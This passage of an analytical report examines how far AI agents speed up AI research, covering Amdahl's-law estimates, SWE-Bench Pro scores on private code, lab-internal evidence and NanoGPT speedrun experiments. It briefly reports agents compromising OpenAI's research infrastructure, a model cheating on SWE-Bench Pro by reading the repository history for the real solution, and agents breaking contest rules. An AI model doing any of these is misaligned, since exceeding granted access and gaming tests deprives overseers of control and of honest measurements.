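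Technical help grew even though the infrastructure is private. OpenAI's staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting it. Attendance fell during the year at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is evidence that assistants can help with private code, although the reports are informal and come from a company that sells coding agents.

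The token figures don't show how the working day is divided. At ten tokens a line, an agent that writes 2,000 lines of code produces 20,000 tokens, while a decision to abandon the project that needed the code might take 20. That decision could easily matter more, and it could take a researcher a week of thought that the count wouldn't include. An agent that watches a training run all night may also produce many tokens without saving anybody any time, if nobody would have stayed up to watch it.

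The small figure for planning has several possible explanations. Agents may be bad at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves. Researchers may also discuss plans in ordinary chats, which a count of coding agents would miss, or planning may take few words. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which fits all of these explanations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes Google as saying that its staff do use AI, to differing degrees, in technical design and in coming up with research ideas.

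Token counts also don't measure the human effort that agents need. OpenAI had another model judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI reported that in mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but someone still has to read what the agents produce.

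### How researchers divide their time

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues recommended that labs track how researchers divide their time, and suggested that outside groups build the software for it. Until labs publish such records, the available evidence is piecemeal. It includes Anthropic's figure of under 10% for direction-setting and the descriptions that Owen collected in 2024. Some of those descriptions included the expectation that AI might automate about half of researchers' hours, but AI has changed a great deal since then.

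One project outside the labs did record how its time was spent. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, a February 2026 pilot study, used AI agents to write multiple-choice exam questions and then evaluated the results. The project took about 80 hours of human time over ten days. About 42 hours went into building and operating the chain of programs that ran the agents, and another 10 into collecting and formatting data. Framing the problem, designing the evaluation and interpreting the results took the remaining 28 hours, or 35%. The agents wrote all the questions, so writing them took hardly any of the researcher's time.

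The 35% figure overstates the share of research that an assistant can't do much about, because the project measured a working day in which AI was already doing a lot. Difficult work takes up a larger share of such a day than it did before, as a fuller version of the formula for overall speed-up shows.

### The bottleneck formula

The simple version treats some work as beyond an assistant's help altogether. It is more realistic to suppose that an assistant helps a little with novel work and a lot with everything else:

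overall speed-up = 1 / (n/a + (1 − n)/b)

Here n is the share of working time that went to novel work before AI, a is the speed-up on novel work, and b is the speed-up on the rest. Programmers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, and it applies to any process with a part that is hard to speed up.

With the invented figures n = 0.3, a = 1.2 and b = 4, three hours of a ten-hour job are novel and seven are routine. With the assistant, the novel part takes 2.5 hours and the routine part 1.75, so the job takes 4.25 hours, a speed-up of about 2.35x. Even if the routine part took no time, the novel part would still take 2.5 hours, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 4x however large b grows.

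The novel work also now takes up 59% of the time, up from 30%, though there is no more of it than before. This is what OpenAI means when it says that the least automatable tasks will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The shift also makes the novel part more worth improving. Before AI, working 25% faster would have saved 1.4 hours on the routine part and 0.6 on the novel part. With the assistant, raising b from 4 to 5 brings the total speedup to 2.56x, while raising a from 1.2 to 1.5 brings it to 2.67x.

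The same reasoning shows that the 35% overstates judgement's share of the job before AI. Suppose the exam project's assistant had the invented speed-ups above. Of every ten hours in the record, the 3.5 spent on judgement would have taken 4.2 hours without AI, and the other 6.5 would have taken 26. Judgement would then have been about 14% of the job before AI, and the overall speed-up would be 3.0x. Putting 0.35 into the formula would give 2.2x instead. Surveys that ask researchers how much of their time now goes on difficult work will tend to make novelty look like a bigger obstacle than it is, unless they also ask how long the routine work used to take.

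The disagreement over n made fairly little difference when assistants gave modest help with everything, but it will matter more as they get better at routine work. With b at 4, a lab that spends 10% of its time on novel work gets a 3.2x speedup, which isn't hugely better than the 2.35x for a lab that spends 30%. With b at 20, the first lab gets 7.8x and the second only 3.5x.

### Bottlenecks that aren't new

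Some of the slow work at a frontier lab is familiar. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that as Claude wrote more code, human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Code review is an old job, and it is slow because people have to understand code before they can trust it.

Suppose one of the seven routine hours in the invented example was review, which the assistant couldn't speed up. The job would then take five hours instead of 4.25, and the overall speed-up would fall from 2.35x to 2x. That assumes the amount of code stays the same, and review would take longer if agents wrote several times as much. A lab might therefore gain much less than its assistants' skill suggests, even if the newness of its work had no effect. In line with this, Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's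 figure that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

Pistillo and colleagues expect labs to respond by handing over the slow steps too, because each step a lab automates brings a bigger gain than the one before. If a process has ten equal steps, making the first one instant speeds up the whole by 11%. Making the ninth instant doubles the speed, from 5x to 10x. The last steps left are likely to be review and decisions, so a lab under competitive pressure has a strong reason to automate them even if its agents aren't very good at them. So far, labs have handed over decisions the least.

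### When cheap work multiplies

The formula assumes that people do the same tasks in the same proportions as before, only faster. But when a task takes less time, people do more of it. A researcher who can get an experiment coded in ten minutes will run some that weren't worth an afternoon of coding.

Suppose the researcher in the example still works ten hours, three on novel work and seven on routine work. With the same speed-ups, that work would have taken 31.6 hours without AI, which looks like a gain of about 3.2x rather than 2.35x. This figure grows without limit as b, the speed-up on routine work, increases. But the researcher has done only 20% more novel work, and the rest of the gain is routine work that may not have been worth doing before. This is one reason to be careful with self-reports of increased output.

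There is some evidence that the mix is changing. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model of that name, includes records of 769 tasks from 56 participants. AI was involved in 96.5% of the tasks with a clear answer about its use. Participants were asked how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI, with the same scope and quality, and they rated 33.2% of the tasks infeasible. The formula doesn't work for these tasks because the time without AI has no finite value. "Infeasible" is the participants' own judgement, and it may sometimes mean that nobody would have bothered to do the task.

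Extra routine work can make up for a shortage of judgement, because a researcher can try two designs instead of choosing between them. If that works, the 4x ceiling no longer holds and computing power becomes the limit. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing had also grown a lot, so agents can't be the only cause. Once all the chips are in use, someone still has to choose which experiments to run.

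## Private code and infrastructure the model has never seen

Labs do most of their building and running in private code, so how much assistants can help depends heavily on how well they handle code they weren't trained on. An agent can learn a good deal about a codebase while it works, and a lab can also train a model on its own code.

### How an agent finds its way around

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample task from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. The site's import program got book information from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb, and the task was to add Google Books as a fallback. Open Library's code is public, but an agent would do the job in much the same way if it weren't.

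The agent starts with a description of the task and ordinary command-line tools. It searches the code for likely words, such as "ISBNdb", opens the files that match, and follows function names from file to file until it finds where the program contacts Amazon. Everything it reads goes into its context. Then it edits the files, runs the project's tests, reads any error messages and tries again. The model doesn't need to have seen the code before, though it helps to have seen a lot of similar code.

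An agent can search only for what it thinks to look for, so it may miss a routine that a lab's engineers call by a private nickname instead of the textbook term. Reading more widely uses up context. Deng's team had GPT-5 classify the failed attempts of several models. GPT-5 attributed about a third of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to running out of context and nearly a fifth to reading files repeatedly without starting on a solution.

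Those were 2025 models, and an agent can now hand the searching to a second model, which reads many files and passes on only the relevant passages. Morph, which sells such a search model, reported in March 2026 that adding it to Claude Opus 4.6 cut the time taken by 28% but raised the success rate by only about two percentage points. So by then, poor searching was probably slowing the agent down more than causing failures.

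Many teams also keep a file of notes for agents, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. The file might explain how to start a test run, which functions are obsolete, or why a routine looks odd. It contains only what somebody thought to write down. In the Open Library task, the program had to contact a particular web address and fall back on Google Books only when a request included two particular settings. Nobody could guess those details from an instruction to add Google Books.

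Deng's team therefore wrote out such requirements for every task, along with the names to give new functions where the tests depended on them. Without these details, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Part of that fall is artificial, because the tests look for particular names and behaviour and can reject a sound solution that does things differently, even though an engineer could fix a wrong name in a minute. But the experiment suggests that agents depend heavily on someone telling them what the files leave out. At a lab, some of that information will be known only to a colleague.

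Running the code makes up for some of the missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built by the data company Scale AI, when it was limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. With up to 250 steps and no cost cap, it solved 42.7%, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Labs can afford plenty of steps. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

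An agent that needs 20 attempts to fix a fault will finish in 20 minutes if each test takes a minute, but in two and a half days if each takes three hours. Some faults appear only on thousands of chips or after thousands of training steps, like the jump in loss that the DeepSeek team saw at step 12,000. A lab won't repeat such a run for every guess, so the agent has to work from records of the failed run or try to reproduce the fault on a small copy, where it may not occur.

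Error messages also correct the habits a model brings from public code, but only when those habits cause errors. If an agent calls a function the lab has deleted, the program will stop, but if it replaces custom code with the usual method, as agents did with Karpathy's gradient-sharing routine, there may be no error.

Alex Gu, a doctoral student at MIT who led a 2025 study of AI and software engineering, told Brodsky in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* that models had seen relatively little of specialised libraries and rarer programming languages. Working with them therefore meant extrapolating, which is often harder than repeating familiar code. His team concluded that agents tended to be less effective on old systems, scientific computing and internal tools with little documentation, and parts of a lab's infrastructure fit that description.

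Gu gave the interview in July 2025, five months before coding agents improved sharply. Even for that year's models, scarcity can't be the whole explanation. JavaScript and TypeScript are among the most widely used languages, but in Deng's tests models generally did worse on them than on the much less common Go. The JavaScript projects may have been harder.

Labs also restrict what agents can access. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter limits. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because of evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Broad access to a lab's systems lets an agent learn more about them but also do more damage, so the most capable model may not be available for all of the work.

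### Training a model on the lab's own code

A lab can also train a model on its own code. The simplest way is to continue pre-training on the private files, so that the model learns to predict them as it learned to predict public code. The lab can also have the model practise on old changes to the codebase. It restores the files to their state before a change, asks the model to make the change again, and scores the attempt with the tests that came with the original change. Deng's team built its benchmark tasks this way, from successive versions of each project, and cites earlier work that also used similar tasks for training. A lab with years of recorded changes could make many such tasks.

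A model trained on private code still has to read the current files, because the code keeps changing. If engineers rename a function a week after training ends, the model will tend to use the old name. Practice on past code changes covers only those with good tests, and it may not show the model why engineers made a change or what they had already tried and dropped. A lab that sells its models also has to consider that one might repeat private code to a customer, which is a reason to keep a separate version for staff or to leave the most sensitive code out of training.

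Labs say little about whether they train models on their own private code. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.4 on public material, material from partners, and material provided by users, trainers and researchers, but it doesn't say whether this included its own codebase. So when an agent does well on a lab's private code, outsiders can't tell whether it learned the code during the task or in training.

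### Tests on private company code

Tests on other companies' code avoid that problem as long as the code stays private. For some years the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked. OpenAI, which created the set in 2024, called it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

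SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 open projects whose licences make training on them legally awkward for companies. Another 276 come from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups and keeps private. The rest are held in reserve. Every task requires changing at least ten lines, and the average solution changes 107 lines across four files. As in SWE-bench, a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests.

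In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 25.9% and 15.7%. Newer models do far better on both sets. The table compares the four models that Scale AI ran with the same agent software on both sets. The public scores come from Scale Labs, and the private ones come from Morph's copy of Scale's private leaderboard as of 14 September 2026.

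| Model | Public code | Private code | Share of public score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 91% |

Some older rows on the two leaderboards exaggerate the gap between public and private scores. Claude Sonnet 4 is listed at 42.7% on public tasks and 9.1% on private ones, but the private score comes from the 2025 paper, which allowed only 50 steps. Under that limit, the model scored 17.6% on the public tasks. The choice of agent software affects scores about as much as whether the code is private. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on public tasks with OpenAI's own agent software and 41.0% with Scale's.

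If unfamiliarity caused the whole gap in the table, Muse Spark 1.1 would lose about one in six of its successes on private code. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the gain from a year of better models and looser limits, which raised the best private score from 17.8% to 51.5%. The private scores have a margin of error of about six points either way, so Claude Opus 4.6 may have done no worse on private code, though GPT-5.4 almost certainly did worse.

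It isn't clear that unfamiliarity caused the gap. In 2025, success on the public tasks ranged from under 10% for every model on some projects to over 50% for certain models on others. With only 11 public projects and 18 private ones, the startups' code could easily have been a bit harder for reasons unrelated to the models' training.

The public scores may also be too high. The files that agents received included each project's full history, in which an agent could look up the real solution. Morph cites a report from March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 tasks when run with the same software used for the scores in the table. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a fix that hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, the website where much public code is stored. Scale hasn't published whether the scores in the table came before or after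 the fix. An agent might be able to use the history on private tasks as well, but it couldn't download a startup's code from GitHub. Some of the gap could therefore come from cheating that was possible only on public code.

Even the private tasks are a mild test of how well a model would handle a frontier lab's code. They come from startups that make consumer apps, business software and developer tools, which probably rely mostly on public libraries that a model knows well. At a lab, private code may call other private code, several layers deep, and run on thousands of chips. The tasks also come with the careful written requirements that made such a difference in Deng's experiment.

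Scale's private leaderboard also had no scores for the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% using Anthropic's own software, but only on the public tasks.

### What labs report about their own systems

The labs' own evidence concerns private code, though most of it is less systematic. At OpenAI, researchers who can't get something to work can ask colleagues for help in an internal support channel. The number of new posts there each day has fallen in 2026, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance at office hours has also fallen, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time improving its systems.

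The decline in questions posted to the channel is better evidence than a success story, because nobody chose the individual cases. Experiments per researcher rose over the same period, which should have produced more questions. But other things could have reduced them, such as the system improvements or the July restrictions, which cut the amount of reinforcement learning for a while. A researcher who gets a plausible wrong answer from an agent also doesn't post in the channel, at least not that day. The decline shows that researchers at OpenAI now usually take such problems to an agent first, but not how often the agent is right.

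Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days, so the speed-up was 8x to 12x, assuming eight-hour days.

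No public document would have told Claude which option was causing the crashes in Anthropic's systems. Claude could find out because crashes are among the easiest faults to test for, and there were tens of thousands of jobs to look at. A bug that made the model slightly worse without stopping any jobs would have been much harder to trace by changing settings. Anthropic also chose this example to show what Claude can do, so it is weak evidence of how often a case goes this well.

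In April 2026 Claude also made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, or a little over one working day per fix. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the estimate doesn't measure time saved. The work was also product maintenance rather than research.

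Anthropic says the job would have been so slow because fixing other people's bugs is painstaking and people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar material in their heads. This applies to private code too, since most of a large company's code is unfamiliar to most of its staff. Like an agent, an engineer who didn't write a piece of code has to search it, read it, run it and ask around, but does so far more slowly. An agent's lack of training on private code may therefore be less of a disadvantage than one would expect, because the person it is helping often doesn't know the code either.

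Two of Anthropic's other figures aren't based on a hand-picked success. Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though part of the increase could come from changes in what staff asked for. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website before they reached users. Anthropic's own engineers had missed those bugs. Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms, which people would have had to spend time checking.

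### OpenAI's test on its own past problems

OpenAI has two systematic tests on its private code. Monorepo-Bench uses past changes to a large internal codebase. The agent gets the files as they were before each change and a written description of what to change, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 research and engineering problems from inside the company, such as a strange measurement during training, an unexplained loss of performance or a subtle bug. Each delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve. The model gets the code and the records of the runs and has to identify and explain the cause.

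| Model | Monorepo-Bench | OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.33% | 4.16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.00% | 7.5% |

These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published in March 2026, with the smaller model added later that month. The best score on the Q&A test at that time was 8.33%, by the older GPT-5.2 Codex. All three models failed nearly every time. The test has 20 problems, each worth five percentage points, so the models' scores differ by less than one problem, and the smaller GPT-5.4 model's higher score is probably luck.

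GPT-5.4 did about 14 times as well on Monorepo-Bench as on the Q&A test, although both use OpenAI's private material. The tests differ in the kind of problem they set. Monorepo-Bench gives the agent a clear description of a change that somebody has already worked out, whereas in the Q&A test the model has to find out for itself what is wrong. If the main obstacle were that the code was private, GPT-5.4 should have done badly on both tests, and any training on OpenAI's codebase should have helped with both.

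The two sets of problems also differ in difficulty. OpenAI picked the Q&A problems because they had stumped its own staff, which is the opposite of how Anthropic picked the training crash, so the 4% score is a poor guide to everyday troubleshooting. The score is compatible with the falling traffic in the support channel, since most questions there are presumably easier than one that occupies a team for more than a day. The Q&A test also has no human score under the same conditions. The teams that solved these problems may have run new experiments, and an engineer with only the old code and records might also have got most of them wrong. The test gives no credit for a partial answer, such as narrowing ten possible causes down to two, which could still save a researcher hours.

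OpenAI's models have probably improved since March. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a short prompt, had found the training settings, chosen the chips and run the script for the last stage of training a smaller model, Luna. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the claim. Sol also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a new internal test of how well a model can help improve AI. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol and its two sister models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI had defined in March as the performance of a good mid-career research engineer.

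## New architectures and training methods

GPT-5.4 did well on OpenAI's private code when somebody had already worked out what to change, but badly otherwise. Research on new architectures and training methods involves both situations, since a researcher can ask an assistant to implement an idea that wasn't in its training data, or ask it for the idea. By the summer of 2026 assistants could often build a method from a description, sometimes after a lot of debugging, but there was little sign of them inventing one. Most of the evidence comes from contests to train one small model, so it may not apply to frontier labs.

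### Building a method from its description

Researchers usually test this skill by taking a recent paper with public code, removing the code for the new method, and asking a model to reimplement it from the paper's description. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) has 100 such tasks from 36 papers on language processing. For each task, the model gets the paper's passage on the algorithm, an outline of the missing function, and the rest of the project's code. Ten test cases then check the function it writes. DeepSeek's constrained connections would make a good task of this type. The model would read that each row and column of H must sum to 1, find the empty function in the training program, and write the rescaling routine.

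A model that saw a paper's code in training could pass a test of reproducing it without understanding the method. SciReplicate-Bench used only papers from 2024 to reduce that risk. Testers can also compare a model's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff. If it does about as well on the later papers, it probably isn't relying on memory, though the later papers may be harder or easier. Testers need new papers for each generation of models, because a model released in 2026 has very probably seen the papers of 2024 and their code.

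*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests agents on 19 tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun contest. In each task, the agent starts with a program that once held the record and tries to reproduce the next improvement, either with no hint or with one of three kinds of hint. An agent with a detailed hint only has to build the improvement, while one without a hint also has to think of it. Models of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Karpathy had his trouble with nanochat in the same year, so it wasn't peculiar to his codebase.

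Models have improved a lot since then. On CORE-Bench, which gives an agent a published paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results, Anthropic reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But the agent receives the method's code, so these results are only weak evidence that it could write that code itself.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for automated research, gives some evidence of how well AI models can implement training methods. In it, 18 models spent days trying to improve the training of a small language model. One model, Kimi K3, tried an existing optimizer called SOAP. Its first version ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual optimizer. Kimi K3 then tested its version on a toy problem with a known answer and found that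 it was moving the parameters almost at right angles to the gradient, so they hardly improved. Fixing the fault reduced the loss to 3.57, which was still too high, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP.

Grok 4.5 twice rejected row normalization, a technique that other models used successfully, because of scaling bugs in its own code. When code for an unfamiliar method contains a small mistake, it often runs without any error but gives a poor result, so the method looks like a bad idea. People also reject good methods for this reason, but an agent that works unsupervised for days can discard many of them before anyone notices.

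### Where the speedrun's gains came from

The NanoGPT speedrun is the largest public collection of small improvements to training. Contestants use eight H100 graphics chips to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. Each record is a program that beats the previous best time, and its code is public. In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period 36 contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31x.

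A METR researcher went through the records with the help of Claude Code and sorted them by where the idea came from.

| Source of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up | Halvings of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Using the Flash Attention 3 library | 6.7x | 2.7 |
| Adapted, with significant changes | A pattern of connections borrowed from another kind of network | 3.0x | 1.6 |
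| Invented in the speedrun | Muon, a new optimizer | 1.6x | 0.7 |

These gains multiply. The imported ideas would cut the time from 45 minutes to 6.7, the adapted ones would cut it to 2.2, and the invented ones would cut it to 1.4, which matches the real record apart from rounding. The best way to divide the credit is to count halvings, so that going from 40 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 4 to 2. The whole speedrun comes to about five halvings, and the invented ideas supplied 0.7 of them, or about a seventh.

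That seems to support Anthropic's argument that most progress is incremental, but a frontier lab probably depends on invention more than the speedrun did. The speedrun began well behind published research, so early contestants could import years of other people's inventions. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, came from an idea invented in the contest, compared with 33% of records after January 2025. A lab at the frontier has already used most of what is public, so it is more like the later contestants.

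However, each invention added little speed. About 20 records that came from inventions gave a combined 1.6x speedup, or roughly 2.4% each, while the other records averaged about 5%. The inventions may be more valuable outside the contest. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both much bigger models, adopted Muon, and speedrun times don't reflect this wider use.

METR also rated how hard each idea was to see. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21x of the 31x, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5x. One record gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released PyTorch tool for attention.

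The ratings involve considerable judgement. Record 62, Bigram Hash Embedding, counts as invented, though it combines an idea from 2017 with ideas from a recent DeepSeek design. The borrowed pattern of connections in the table counts as adapted. Someone else could reasonably have swapped these ratings, and moving a few big records would change the one-seventh figure. People who disagree about whether language models can invent things may well also differ on which of these human contributions were inventions.

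### Four records with an AI agent

Four of the 77 records, from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent as well as a person. Each came from a specialised system that a team had built for research or optimization.

Hiverge changed how the chips share the work and adjusted connections that skip over layers. Locus combined steps of the loss calculation into one faster routine for the chips. Aster made another routine use memory more efficiently. Station raised the minimum learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and added a stage of training on shorter stretches of text. Station also found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months although the code was public and many were studying it closely.

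METR rated all four ideas shallow to moderate, and none as invented. Four records are too few to conclude that agents can't invent. A third of the later records were inventions, so four picked at random would include no inventions about one time in five. METR found that the four were much like the recent human records.

Nobody has disclosed how many attempts the agents made, how much computing they used or how closely people directed them. An improvement found on the first try would therefore look the same in the record as one found after a thousand. The human records also leave out failed attempts, since contestants don't submit them.

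Contamination is harder to rule out. Starting an agent from the newest record prevents it from copying a later one, but the idea it needs may still be in a paper in its training data. This complicates the comparison with human contestants, but the comparison is still largely valid because they read papers too and got most of their gains that way.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch does record failed experiments. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, it has only three files: a fixed one that prepares the data, a training program that the agent may change freely, and instructions written by a person. The agent changes the training program, trains a small model for five minutes and checks a single score. It keeps the change if it helps, drops it if not, and repeats. One chip can run about 100 experiments this way overnight.

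In the March 2026 run, which Kahn described at the time, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days, and about 20 of them helped. Karpathy then applied those 20 to a larger model, still small by lab standards, and training time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a speed-up of 1.12x, or about 0.6% per change on average. A 3% success rate would discourage a person who had to code every attempt, but it is less of a problem for an agent when each attempt is short.

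The changes were adjustments to the training code and to the network's initial settings. Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better network designs and settings, mostly by random variation or by imitating evolution. Karpathy replied that the older searches were useless by comparison, because his agent wrote whatever code it wanted, learned from earlier experiments and had access to the internet. He has a point about the search method, but the critics also have a point that the agent was still searching for better settings. The gains were real, and a lab would welcome an 11% saving on a large training run.

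### What the same money buys from a person

Agents can be useful without inventing anything if they find ordinary improvements more cheaply than people do. METR (July 2026) proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does, because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out.

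METR estimated that a 1% speedrun improvement by a person costs $2,500. Two prolific contributors had told it that such a gain takes around 16 hours of work, which is $2,400 at $150 an hour, and METR rounded up. It then started six agent runs from record 78, when training took about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on experiments and AI use. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000.

METR estimated that a person with $3,000 would gain about 1.2%, so the best agents matched people up to about that point and then fell behind. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR re-tested their final programs, the gains were only noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of even the best models' changes.

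METR explains the pattern by comparing the agents to apple pickers who can only reach the lower branches. Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, a second run won't achieve as much as the first because most of the low apples are already gone. A taller picker can continue. METR's experiment didn't test whether the high branches correspond to new ideas, though that is a natural guess.

The estimated cost of human work is shaky because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's estimates of how much work recent contributions took. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, which they used inefficiently. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would cost less but wouldn't get much further.

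For a lab, the more important limitation is that the agents worked without human help. A person could have noticed that an agent was chasing noise, or given it an idea to build, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an assistant adds to a researcher's work. METR says people and agents working together could do much better than either alone, though it also cites a 2025 study in which people did worse with AI than without it.

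### When agents have to find something new

Two other tests started agents further from the best known result and still found little invention. *MLRC-Bench* gave agents seven problems from machine-learning competitions, and the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a basic solution and the top human entrants. An AI judge's ratings of how innovative the agents' methods were didn't match how well the methods worked. The best agent ran on an experimental Gemini model that is long out of date, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do.

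The more recent *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the AI company Intology, ran Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch on the speedrun, and they recovered 9.3% of the human progress on the same problems. (The two figures match by coincidence.) The agents used most of their computing to tune numerical settings and rarely tried changes to the algorithm. Claude Code and autoresearch more often reasoned about such changes but tended to avoid building them. This may be sensible for an agent with under three days, because a change of setting takes a minute to code and a new algorithm can take a day to debug.

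Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested AI agents on a track of the speedrun where only the optimizer and its settings may change, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Over two weeks in the spring, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

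In one stage of Prime Intellect's project, two agents could test an idea only if it passed a novelty check. Neither improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect has reason to want agents to look inventive, so its report that they weren't is fairly credible. But it didn't test human researchers under the same rule, and most original ideas people have for optimizers also fail.

The results from the other stages show how much the agents relied on people. Codex reached 3,296 steps by itself, 3,205 after it saw Claude's notes, and eventually 2,950 in later stages that built on both agents' earlier work and on methods that human contestants had published in the meantime. One of those methods, Contra-Muon, became part of Claude's record. Claude found it only because it had stopped working and, when somebody restarted it, looked again at what contestants had posted. People also stepped in about 100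 times, mostly to check progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken a rule or fixated on one method.

In August Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models on the same track, this time without internet access. The baseline was 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in almost nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap between them. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Kimi K3 52.2% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. These figures are each model's best run, and chance made a sizeable difference: two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day.

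None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method either. Nearly all the models arrived at similar ideas, all close to existing work, and the better models got more out of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. The big improvement between generations was therefore in using known ideas. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new ideas is a real limit or an effect of the contest. The contest rewards each small gain, so an agent has little reason to spend three days on an unusual idea.

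*ResearchGym* (2026) could help to separate these explanations. It takes five papers that conferences selected for special attention, keeps their data, scoring and earlier methods, and withholds the method that made each paper worth publishing. Agents then have to beat strong results with their own ideas, over 39 smaller tasks. This is close to what a lab would like an assistant to do. Because people have already found a better method, an agent's failure can't simply mean that none exists.

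### Speeding up code without changing the method

Anthropic's best-known figures on AI research come from a different sort of task, in which it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Speed-ups multiply, so 52x is nearly as much as three 4x improvements in a row.

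Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a real training speed-up, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was to start with. A program that uses 1.5% of what its chip can do would reach 78% if it were made 52 times as fast. A program that already uses half of the chip's capacity can't go more than twice as fast unless somebody reduces the amount of calculation. Labs spend heavily to make sure their main training code isn't as inefficient as the first program. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative, though Anthropic doesn't say how far the person would get in a week.

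The difference between this and inventing a method is clearest from a simple formula:

training time = number of steps × time per step

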